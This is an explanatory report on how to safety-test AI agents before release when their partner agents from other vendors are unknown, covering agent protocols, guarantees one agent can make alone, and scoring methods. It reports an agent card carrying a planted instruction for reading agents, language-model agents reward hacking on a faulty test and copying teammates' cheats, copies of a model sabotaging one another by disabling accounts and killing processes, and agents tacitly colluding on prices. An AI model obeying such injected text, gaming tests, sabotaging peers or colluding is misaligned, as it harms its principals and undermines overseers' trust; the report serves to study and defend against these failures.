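# Testing AI agents for safety before release when their future partners are unknown

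## How agents from different vendors meet, and what a tester can see

An AI agent is a software system that chooses its own actions as it pursues a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers, and some of these agents now deal with other companies' software. Before release, a developer runs an agent on sample tasks and looks for failures, such as an unauthorised payment or a leaked secret. These tests can miss failures that arise between agents, because an agent's behaviour towards other agents depends partly on what they do. Agents from different vendors can now find one another at run time through shared protocols, so a particular pair may well run together for the first time in a real transaction. How much a developer, a customer or a regulator can still learn beforehand depends partly on how the agents meet.

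Suppose a manufacturer buys brackets, packaging and machine parts from dozens of suppliers. It licenses a purchasing agent from a software company and gives it orders such as 5,000 steel brackets, delivered by the 30th, for no more than €2 each. The agent looks for sellers, many of which sell through agents of their own, and bargains with them. The purchasing agent is the *focal agent*, the agent under test. Each seller's agent is a *partner*, which is any other agent the focal agent interacts with, whether it helps, competes or attacks (many sources prefer "counterparty"). The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the manufacturer. The software company is the *vendor*, which builds and supplies the agent, and the manufacturer is also the *deployer*, which puts it to use. The deployer and the principal can be different. For example, a trade association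 might deploy the agent for its members, each of them a principal.

Agents from the software company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The report presents a version with agents on both sides as a near-term extension of this working system.

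### Inside a language-model agent

Most of these agents run on a large language model, a system that takes text as input and produces text as output. Reid and colleagues describe three components of an agent. The model plans. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input; it may also include checkpoints where a human has to approve a step. The scaffold is software that gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. Together, the components run a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Reid and colleagues do not call a system without this loop an agent.

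For the purchasing agent, the model might decide to request three quotes, the harness would send the requests, and the sellers' replies would come back as text for the model to read before it decides what to do next. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and prone to lose track of a task over long exchanges. A partner's messages can therefore influence the focal agent a good deal without any change to its code.

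Two protocols cover most of the connections such an agent makes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. The purchasing agent would use it to look up stock levels or file an invoice. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, standardises how one agent hands work to another. The difference between tools and agents matters because a tool comes with a description meant to explain what it does, whereas another agent may plan, bargain and change course on behalf of its own principal.

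### One exchange, step by step

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) divides an exchange into roughly five steps. The purchasing agent is the client, and the seller's agent is the remote agent.

The client first finds the seller by fetching a file called an *agent card*, by default from a standard address on the seller's web domain. It can also get the card from a private registry, or a person can configure the address by hand. The specification defines no standard interface for registries, so which sellers the purchasing agent meets depends on choices outside the protocol.

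Next the client reads the card. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines fourteen fields, eight of them required (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026, *We Have All the Cards*). The required fields include the agent's name, a description, the network addresses where it accepts requests, and a list of skills, each with a free-text description and sample requests. Optional fields hold a cryptographic signature and state how a client must authenticate. The client's model reads the free text and decides whether to deal with this seller, typically with no human watching.

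The purchasing agent then authenticates by one of the declared methods and sends a *message* requesting a quote on 5,000 brackets. A message can hold text, files or structured data. The seller's agent may answer at once. For anything longer, it opens a *task*, a unit of work with its own identifier and a defined set of states. A task starts as "submitted" and then becomes "working". If the seller's agent needs to know whether the buyer would accept two part-deliveries, it sets the task to "input required", and the task pauses until the purchasing agent replies. A similar state covers missing credentials. A task ends when it is "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected", and it then accepts no further messages.

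The result comes back as an *artifact*, here a quotation document. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of risks in agent protocols, points out that later agents may use such outputs or pass them on, so a seller's quotation could also steer the manufacturer's finance agent.

For a tester, the central fact about A2A is that the remote agent stays opaque throughout. The client gets a card, a task identifier, a sequence of states and whatever content the remote agent returns, but not that agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this opacity lets companies cooperate without exposing how their systems work, but makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder.

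### Who governs the protocols, and who uses them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body launched in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the protocol joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's main backers. The foundation began with fewer than 40 members; the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) reports 247 in mid-August.

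Usage figures depend on the source and on what is counted. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that the number of organisations supporting A2A had tripled in a year from about 50, and that Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. Some deployments connect agents from separate companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives Huawei as its leading example. Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside other firms' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect. MCP adoption is further along, with more than 110 million downloads a month according to IntuitionLabs' *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a guide revised during 2026. The same guide cautions that membership and project activity do not establish production-grade interoperability or safety.

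Outside measurements are more modest. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. This is a minimum, because a probe of public addresses misses cards in private registries and those that companies exchange directly. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found as of mid-2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them by design. They had yet to see a company deliberately link different agents across its business functions through explicit protocols. Even a satisfied user's system can be very different from the purchasing-agent case. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon describe adopting the protocol to connect specialist agents within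 their own assistant.

*Google A2A Protocol in 2026* reports sceptics' complaint that Google was trying to define a market before that market had real production needs, though its own, milder conclusion is that A2A is alive but not universal. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists half a dozen other schemes for connecting or locating agents, including one launched in the summer of 2026, and quotes a Forrester analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in 2025.

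The two sets of figures are compatible, because a company can support a standard, and even ship it in a product, well before its agents bargain with unfamiliar ones. Open encounters between unfamiliar agents still look uncommon, but the technology for them is in place.

### What a conformance test covers

The testing tools that come with the protocol check conformance, meaning whether an implementation follows the specification. The A2A project publishes the *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, which a developer points at a running agent server. The kit separates compulsory requirements from optional ones, uses the agent card to decide which optional features to test, and grades the result on four levels of compliance. A second tool, a2aproject's *ITK* (2026), checks whether the software libraries that implement A2A work together across languages and versions. This check is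 needed because libraries can lag behind the specification. The JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification froze, according to *A2A v1.0*, the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for developers. Informatica's *Step 5. Test A2A compliance* also asks the vendor's customers to run a browser-based inspector on each agent they register.

For a bracket seller's agent, checks of this kind can confirm that the card contains the required fields, that messages have the right format, that the server rejects requests without valid credentials, and that a completed task stays closed. Failing any of these checks can stop a transaction before it starts.

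An agent could pass every one of them and still quote for brackets that the seller does not have, or keep probing for the highest price the manufacturer will pay. The specification covers only the form of an exchange, not the partner's aims or conduct. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues explain that a signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but a correctly signed card may still contain false claims. Two annotators reviewed their 310 public cards and, after settling ten disagreements, judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card had passed the structural check. Amid ordinary marketing copy, its description included an instruction for any agent reading it to make the advertised service its top recommendation for a whole class of tools. The annotators read only the text of the cards, so even the 282 benign labels do not show how those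 agents behave once a task begins.

Agents can also misunderstand each other when their messages are correctly formatted. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" that two companies interpret differently. If the manufacturer's "deadline" is the day the brackets arrive and the seller's is the day they leave the warehouse, both agents follow the format, but the brackets arrive late and the production line stops.

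Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols against six requirements for collective decisions among agents. They found that A2A has no rule for when a decision must go to a human and no tamper-evident log from which someone could later reconstruct it. A paused task can wait for a human's approval, but the protocol does not require either side to get it. Eon's engineers found a related gap in production, where A2A did not carry the identity of the person who made the original request. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, regards identity as the unsettled problem of the whole stack, since a request that has passed through several agents may arrive with no clear record of whose authority it carries. Conformance testing shows that two agents can communicate, so it is best treated as a precondition for safety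 testing.

### Three deployment tiers

How much more a tester can see depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that all interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent in the system. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent dealt only with its own stock-control and finance agents, a tester could read every instruction and log, and could run the complete system before release. Testing is difficult even with this visibility, because the number of possible system states multiplies with each added agent, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs, and agents adapt to one another. Even here, the authors see a wide gap between what organisations evaluate before deployment and what happens afterwards. They also warn that companies may place a system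 in this tier by mistake. For example, a customer-service agent built for human customers no longer belongs there once a customer sends a personal agent instead.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or adopt from a mediator such as a marketplace. The purchasing agent would be in this tier if it bought only from suppliers with a standing contract. Its tester knows who owns the partner agents and what those owners have promised. By default, the tester cannot see the partners' design, configuration or running state, and each company's logs cover only its own systems. The tester can see more only if the agreement provides for it, for instance by requiring members to disclose which models they use or by setting up a joint testing environment.

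In *open environments*, no central authority binds the participants, and the purchasing agent may deal with any seller whose card it finds. Like any client, a tester can learn about some of the sellers that exist today by reading public cards and sending messages to live agents. Reid and colleagues treat distrust as the default in this tier, with every interaction contained and verified.

An agent's tier depends on how it is deployed, not on its technology. The same purchasing agent is in the federated tier if the manufacturer restricts it to forty contracted suppliers, and in the open tier once someone lifts that restriction. A vendor that sells to many deployers may not know which tier it is testing for.

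### What the developer does not know

Developers testing the vendor's agent for the open tier know that agent thoroughly and the protocol well, but they lack at least five pieces of information about the sellers' agents.

Testers do not know which models the partners run on, and none of the fourteen fields on an agent card is meant for that information. This matters even when the partner is honest, because agents that share a model tend to miss the same things, and the errors of different models also overlap. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A purchasing agent may therefore fail to notice an error in a seller's quotation because it is prone to the same error.

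The partners' instructions are hidden too. Two sellers can license the same agent from the same vendor and configure it differently, one to quote its best price at once and the other to open high and concede slowly. These instructions reflect the sellers' aims, which usually match the buyer's only in part, since both sides gain if the sale goes through but want different prices. A few sellers may have no brackets to sell and want only the deposit.

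The developers also cannot say how many partners there will be. The purchasing agent might face one seller or several hundred. Bidders that appear to compete can be instances of a single design, all with the same flaws. A test with one seller would also miss the effects of large numbers, such as many agents reacting to the same price signal at the same moment.

Finally, partners can change after the test. A seller can replace the model or rewrite the instructions behind its agent overnight while keeping the same address. The card has a version number field, but the seller fills it in, and a conformance check cannot detect whether the agent's behaviour has changed under the same number. Some agents also adjust their strategy over repeated dealings without an update.

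## Safety properties one agent can guarantee alone and those it cannot

The purchasing agent's developers cannot see a seller's model, instructions or aims, but they can guarantee some things about the agent without knowing them. If the manufacturer's payment system refuses any payment that would take the agent's total above €10,000, the agent cannot spend more than that, whoever the seller is. The developers cannot guarantee that the brackets will arrive by the 30th, because the seller could fail to send them. Developers who separate these two kinds of promise before testing know which results will hold with unknown partners and which may hold only with the partners in the test.

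### Unilateral and joint properties

A *joint history* is the complete, ordered record of every agent's messages, payments and other actions in an interaction. Here, a *safety property* is a set of permitted joint histories, and any history outside the set is a failure. For example, the property "never spend more than €10,000" permits every history in which the purchasing agent's payments total €10,000 or less. Computer scientists often reserve "safety" for properties that rule out a bad event and use "liveness" for those that require a good event to happen eventually, but the definition here covers both.

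An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. Write π for the focal agent's policy, σ for the policies of all its partners, and H(π, σ) for the set of histories that can occur when they run together. A property P is *unilateral* if

there exists a π such that, for every σ, H(π, σ) ⊆ P.

This means that the focal agent has a policy that keeps every possible history within the permitted set, whatever its partners do. If it has no such policy, P is *joint*.

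The order of the two conditions matters because the developer has to fix π before meeting σ. For example, two companies interpret the "deadline" field differently. If the developer knows the seller, it can choose a reading that avoids the mix-up, but no single reading matches every seller.

A property is unilateral if an agent following some policy could guarantee it alone, but the agent under test may not follow such a policy and may violate the property daily. An agent can also satisfy some unilateral properties by doing nothing. For example, an agent that never buys anything never overspends. A developer therefore has to state what the agent must accomplish as well as what it must avoid.

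### Four promises about the purchasing agent

One agent can guarantee the spending cap alone, and the cap is easy to verify if something other than the model enforces it. Suppose the payment service keeps a running total and rejects any order that would take it past €10,000, the price of 5,000 brackets at €2 each. A seller might persuade the model to place an order that exceeds the cap, but the service would still reject it. A tester can check this without any sellers by trying to exceed the cap. One test is to send two orders at the same instant that together exceed it, since the service might check both against the same old total and approve them.

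A cap that exists only as a line in the model's instructions is much weaker. The property is still unilateral, but the evidence that this agent respects it comes from sample conversations, and an unfamiliar seller may write a message unlike any in the sample. Even the external cap holds only if no partner can break into the payment service. It also limits only the amount, so the agent can spend €10,000 on brackets that do not exist without exceeding it.

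It is harder to say whether the agent alone can keep the reserve price secret, meaning the most the manufacturer will pay per bracket. The agent can guarantee alone that it never sends the number, and a filter on outgoing messages can largely enforce this. But if the agent turns down €2.05 and takes €1.98, the seller has still learned roughly where the limit lies. Full secrecy would mean that the seller sees the same behaviour whether the limit is €2 or €2.40, and checking this requires comparing more than one history. The agent can guarantee full secrecy alone, but only if it barely bargains, for example by making one low offer taken from a public price index and leaving if the seller refuses.

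An agent that does bargain leaks something, and how much depends partly on the seller's skill at inference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built this dependence into their measure for language-model agents. A second model plays the other party. It starts with no knowledge of the principal's private record, reads the agent's reply and reconstructs whatever private facts it can. A judge model then gives each fact i a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for how fully the opponent recovered it, and each fact has a severity weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3. Leakage is the weighted average

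L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If a reply reveals the budget (weight 3, score 1), hints at the delivery date (weight 1, score 0.33) and reveals nothing about a third fact (weight 2, score 0), leakage is 3.33/6, or about 56%.

Average leakage was 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 37% and 58% for three small open models. Training against an opponent model cut the small models' leakage to between 6% and 19% and slightly improved their success at the task. The researchers also tested two of the trained models against a different opponent, and more than four-fifths of the reduction remained. Leakage still depended on how hard the opponent tried. When the researchers pooled one opponent's attempts at four settings of randomness, it recovered 26–39% more private facts than at any single setting. A leakage score is therefore an estimate for a particular opponent making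 a particular number of attempts, and a real seller who remembers last year's orders starts with more knowledge than the opponent in these tests.

One agent cannot guarantee freedom from deadlock alone, because it depends on how both agents behave. Suppose the seller's agent will not quote until it has a delivery address, because freight depends on distance, and the purchasing agent will not release the address until it has a quote, because the site is confidential. Each agent may pass every test with a more forthcoming partner, yet together they wait for ever. On its own, the purchasing agent can make the narrower guarantee that it will stop waiting, for instance by cancelling after 24 hours. But cancelling does not produce any brackets, and completing a deal that suits both principals still depends on both agents.

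*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) reports stalling of this general kind among language-model agents. In its four simulated environments, several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems varied by model and environment, and included stalling as teams grew. For the food orders, the researchers blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than running them again.

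Tacit price collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so, is also joint. The purchasing agent's policy cannot stop two sellers from both quoting €1.95 for brackets that cost €1.20 to make. One seller's good conduct cannot guarantee competitive prices either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for pricing algorithms in a market with two sellers.

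In the model, the first seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which over time earns at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm, and may draw its prices from a fixed lottery, regardless of what the first seller does. With such a lottery, the second seller cannot threaten to punish undercutting, which is how economists usually explain collusion, but prices still settle well above the competitive level. If the lottery is suitable, the second seller's price is high often enough that the first earns most by pricing high and selling only when the second's price is even higher. The second seller makes the remaining sales. The proofs guarantee only that prices reach a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in the paper's numerical results they reach about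 74% of it or more.

Prices do fall to the competitive level if both sellers meet a stricter condition, *no swap regret*. A seller meets it if it could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another throughout, such as charging €1.60 every time it had charged €1.80. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which calls this condition calibrated regret, describes an audit for it that uses only one seller's data. An auditor could therefore run it without seeing the rivals' algorithms, but competitive prices are guaranteed only if both sellers pass. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly distinguishes one firm's own non-competitive pricing from collusion, in which several firms' behaviour together sustains the price. A regulator can police each firm's own pricing separately but needs data on several firms to detect collusion.

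Language-model agents reach similar outcomes without special training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed on price, each maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each deployer could block its own agent's private messages, but in this experiment removing private messages did not prevent the agents from coordinating prices.

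### Conditional guarantees

Many useful promises are *conditional guarantees* of the form "if my partners do A, I ensure G". Such a guarantee holds if some policy π keeps every history within G for all partners that satisfy A. It does not cover other partners. The idea comes from software engineering. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) starts from the observation that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, so engineers must specify the environment along with the system. The resulting pair (A, G) is an *assume-guarantee contract*. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) defines a contract as realisable if the system has a strategy that ensures G on every run in which the environment satisfies A.

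Contracts let engineers check each component separately, but combining the components takes care. *Composing Specifications*, also by Abadi and Lamport, traces the difficulty to circular assumptions. Each component has to behave correctly only when its environment does, and each is part of the others' environment. Suppose the buyer and the seller exchange technical drawings, and each agent's contract is "if you keep my drawings secret, I keep yours secret". If both agents leak the drawings on the first day, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false.

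*Conjoining Specifications*, a later paper by Abadi and Lamport, replaced the plain "if A then G" with a stronger condition, that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. On day one no assumption has failed yet, so both agents must keep the drawings secret. Both assumptions are then true through day one, so both agents must keep the secret on day two, and so on indefinitely. The same argument does not work for liveness. If each agent promises only to reply once the other has written, both can stay silent forever without breaking a promise, much as in the deadlock over the delivery address.

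For a purchasing agent, it is important to choose an assumption about the seller that somebody can check. "A quotation stays valid for 48 hours" is far better than "the seller negotiates in good faith", because the agent itself can notice when the seller doesn't honour a quotation. An outsider could hardly tell from a log whether a seller was negotiating in good faith.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

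Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers a conditional, numerical guarantee for automated driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that road tests could show that a self-driving car was safe. To demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours, a developer would need roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

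They also ruled out promising that a car will never be in a collision. A car boxed in on a multi-lane highway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it, and avoiding every such situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". In the terms used here, "no collision" is a joint property for any car in traffic. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes a collision, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else.

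The simplest case is a single lane in which nobody reverses. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car assumes that the front car will brake no harder than a_max. It allows itself a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_acc, and after that it brakes at a_min or harder. The smallest safe gap is then

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

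or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the first second, the rear car covers up to 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m and reaches up to 23 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 23²/8 = 66.1 m. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap therefore has to be at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m.

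The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions is by induction over successive dangerous periods. The gap must fall below d_min before a collision can happen. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond as the rule requires, so the dangerous period ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, which must not set off again until the gap is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the model for motion along the lane and proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that no collision occurs.

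All of this depends on how quickly the front car stops. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m. A rear car that started 62.6 m behind and brakes at the minimum rate needs 87.6 m but has only 82.6 m, so it hits the front car at about 6 m/s. If the front car stops dead against a lorry, the impact speed is about 14 m/s. The rear car has followed its rule in both cases. A developer could drop the assumption about the front car's braking by treating every car ahead as stationary, which raises the gap to 87.6 m, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow if cars did this. They want regulators to set the values, since a higher a_max makes the assumption safer but requires more cautious driving.

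The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists minimum assumptions of this kind about other road users. But according to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026), it does not prescribe how the automated car itself must behave and does not guarantee that conforming cars are safe with one another.

RSS does better, at least in theory. A car works out its proper response to each other car separately and then obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration, so it can deal with any number of partners. If every road user meets the assumptions and follows the rules, nobody collides, so the individual guarantees add up to the joint property. An added rule could break this, though. If the front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car with one vehicle braking ahead and another closing in behind would be required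 to brake and speed up at the same time. Contracts for purchasing agents would need the same care to avoid conflicts, and they would be harder to write because a seller that writes free text has no obvious counterpart to a maximum braking rate.

### Behaviour measured alone and in company

Developers can misjudge even a unilateral property if they measure it only when the agent works alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and an instruction not to tailor its code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid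 then put agents into teams where they could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a cheating submission pass the automatic check, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate's influence was only part of the cause. A third of the team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that a submission only had to pass the visible tests to be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Another experiment measured the teammate's influence more fairly by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 44% of cases, gpt-5.6-terra in 17% and gpt-4.1 in 9%. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86%, respectively. Rejecting cheats gave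 only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. An agent can always stop and report the fault in this way, so refusing to cheat is a unilateral property. The solo test failed to show whether gpt-5.6-luna had that property, because it covered only the empty σ. It is less clear how far these results generalise, because all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

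Anthropic's experiments include cases where no single agent could have guaranteed a good outcome. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to convert the same Python program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Each order was harmless by itself, but no result could satisfy all three. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, disabling rival accounts and running scripts that killed competing processes. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, sometimes after one copy had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An agent can guarantee alone that it won't sabotage the others, but whether it completes its assigned conversion also depends on what they do.

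Problems also arose when the agents' instructions did not conflict. Agents that shared a job queue of limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. In another test, four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision such as whom to hire. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A developer could not have predicted the group results from the solo scores. The agents in these experiments were all Claude models, and Anthropic expects behaviour to vary more among agents with different backgrounds.

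### Restricting agents to what they can guarantee alone

One response to these findings is that developers should promise only the safety properties an agent can guarantee alone, and design agents accordingly. Reid and colleagues describe a similar approach for open environments, which they call locking down the operating scope. The deployer narrows the agent's goals and tools until no combination of available actions can cause serious harm. *Circuit breakers* add hard limits on how fast the agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it calls a tool, though Reid and colleagues concede that choosing the thresholds is not trivial.

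Such limits hold against any partner because enforcing them does not depend on the model's judgement. They also make testing much easier. In what Reid and colleagues call containment testing, testers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the restrictions. If they cannot do serious damage with full control of the agent, a seller who merely persuades the model probably cannot either, so testers do not need to simulate sellers to check this.

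Guaranteeing these properties makes the agent less useful. A limit of €1,000 on payments to any one seller would cap the loss to a fraudulent supplier at that amount, but the bracket order is worth up to €10,000, so the agent would have to split it among as many as ten suppliers or ask a person for approval. Keeping the reserve price fully secret would prevent most of the bargaining for which the manufacturer licensed the agent. Reid and colleagues accept that a locked-down agent is far less general-purpose. Their examples are modest, such as a customer portal that gives standard answers or a system that turns claims documents into structured data. The restrictions seem worthwhile for that kind of work, but they would leave a purchasing agent able to do little more than submit orders.

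Joint failures can also happen when every agent respects its own limits. A limit of one request per second per agent keeps a shared queue usable with 100 agents but perhaps not with 10,000, and no single deployer controls how many join. Hard limits can themselves cause a joint failure, for example when a circuit breaker halts the purchasing agent after the seller has made the brackets but before the manufacturer has paid for them.

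Hard limits are therefore best suited to losses that the principal could not absorb or reverse, such as an emptied account. For many other losses, a developer who wants an agent that can bargain needs conditional guarantees, and has to decide in advance how the agent will notice and respond to a broken assumption. For example, if a seller withdraws a 48-hour quotation after ten hours, the agent could commit no more money and pass the case to a person. To check that it does, the developer has to test it with partners that break their side of the contract.

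## Scoring an agent by average, worst case or regret

A developer who tests the purchasing agent with some sellers who honour their contracts and some who break them gets a separate score for each seller. One version of the agent may get excellent prices from honest sellers but lose its deposit to a dishonest one, while a more cautious version slightly overpays every seller. The developer has to combine the scores to choose which version to release, and the three usual ways of combining them can each favour a different version.

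### Three criteria in one table

The *partner population* is the set of partners in the test. Write U(π, σ) for the score that a focal agent with policy π gets with partner σ, averaged over repeated runs. A *best response* to σ is a policy that does best against that one fixed partner, and U*(σ) is its score. The focal agent's *regret* with σ is U*(σ) − U(π, σ), the best score achievable with that partner minus the score the agent achieved. Finally, the *prior* β(σ) is the probability of meeting σ. The three criteria are then

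expected utility: U_avg(π) = Σ_σ β(σ) U(π, σ)

minimum utility: U_min(π) = min_σ U(π, σ)

maximum regret: R_max(π) = max_σ [U*(σ) − U(π, σ)].

A developer wants an agent's average and worst-case scores to be high and its regret to be low. Suppose there are three candidate agents, and each score is a deal's value to the manufacturer, from 0 to 100.

| | Honest seller | Hard-bargaining seller | Manipulative seller | Average | Minimum | Maximum regret |
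|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | | |
| Best achievable | 95 | 60 | 45 | | | |
| Agent A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 86.5 | 10 | 35 |
| Agent B | 70 | 55 | 40 | 68.4 | 40 | 25 |
| Agent C | 85 | 50 | 30 | 81.3 | 30 | 15 |

Agent A has the best average, because its poor result with manipulative sellers affects only one deal in a hundred. Agent B has the best worst-case result. Agent C has the lowest maximum regret, even though it is not the best agent for any of the three types of seller. Its regrets are 10, 10 and 15, while A's regret is 35 with manipulative sellers and B's is 25 with honest ones.

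We now add a seller with almost nothing in stock, with whom even a best response scores only 5. Agent A scores 3 with this seller, B scores 2 and C scores 4. These are now the agents' minimum scores, so B drops from first to last on the worst-case criterion because it scores two points less than C with a seller that no buyer could do much business with. The regrets with this seller are only 2, 3 and 1, so every maximum regret stays the same.

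Some evaluations divide the agent's score by the best achievable score instead of subtracting it from that score. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which tests language-model agents that work out schedules by talking with other agents, does this for each counterpart and reports the average. Dividing can change the ranking. In the table, B's lowest ratio is 74% (70 out of 95) if the hopeless seller is left out, and C's is 67%, so B would beat C. But the hopeless seller matters again when ratios are used, because B gets only 40% of what is achievable there.

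### What a sample of partners can show

The average depends on the prior, which the developer has to guess in an open market. If honest sellers are ten times as common as hard bargainers, agent A has the best average when manipulative sellers make up less than about 21% of the market, agent C when they make up between about 21% and 57%, and agent B when they make up more. Releasing the agent may also change this share, since manipulative sellers have a reason to seek out a buyer that is easy to manipulate.

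Suppose a tester can draw partners at random from a realistic population and records only whether the agent fails. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures with n independently drawn partners is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the agent doesn't fail with any of 300 partners, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to test reinforcement-learning policies, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At 90% confidence, about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%.

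Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to agents, because the model that judges the transcripts can miss failures. If it detects only half of them, 300 transcripts with no detected failures give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

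The draws also have to be independent. Thirty conversations with each of ten seller agents give 300 conversations but sample only ten partners. If the agent has no failures in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of new seller agents that would cause a failure is about 26%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also requires the test inputs to represent those in deployment.

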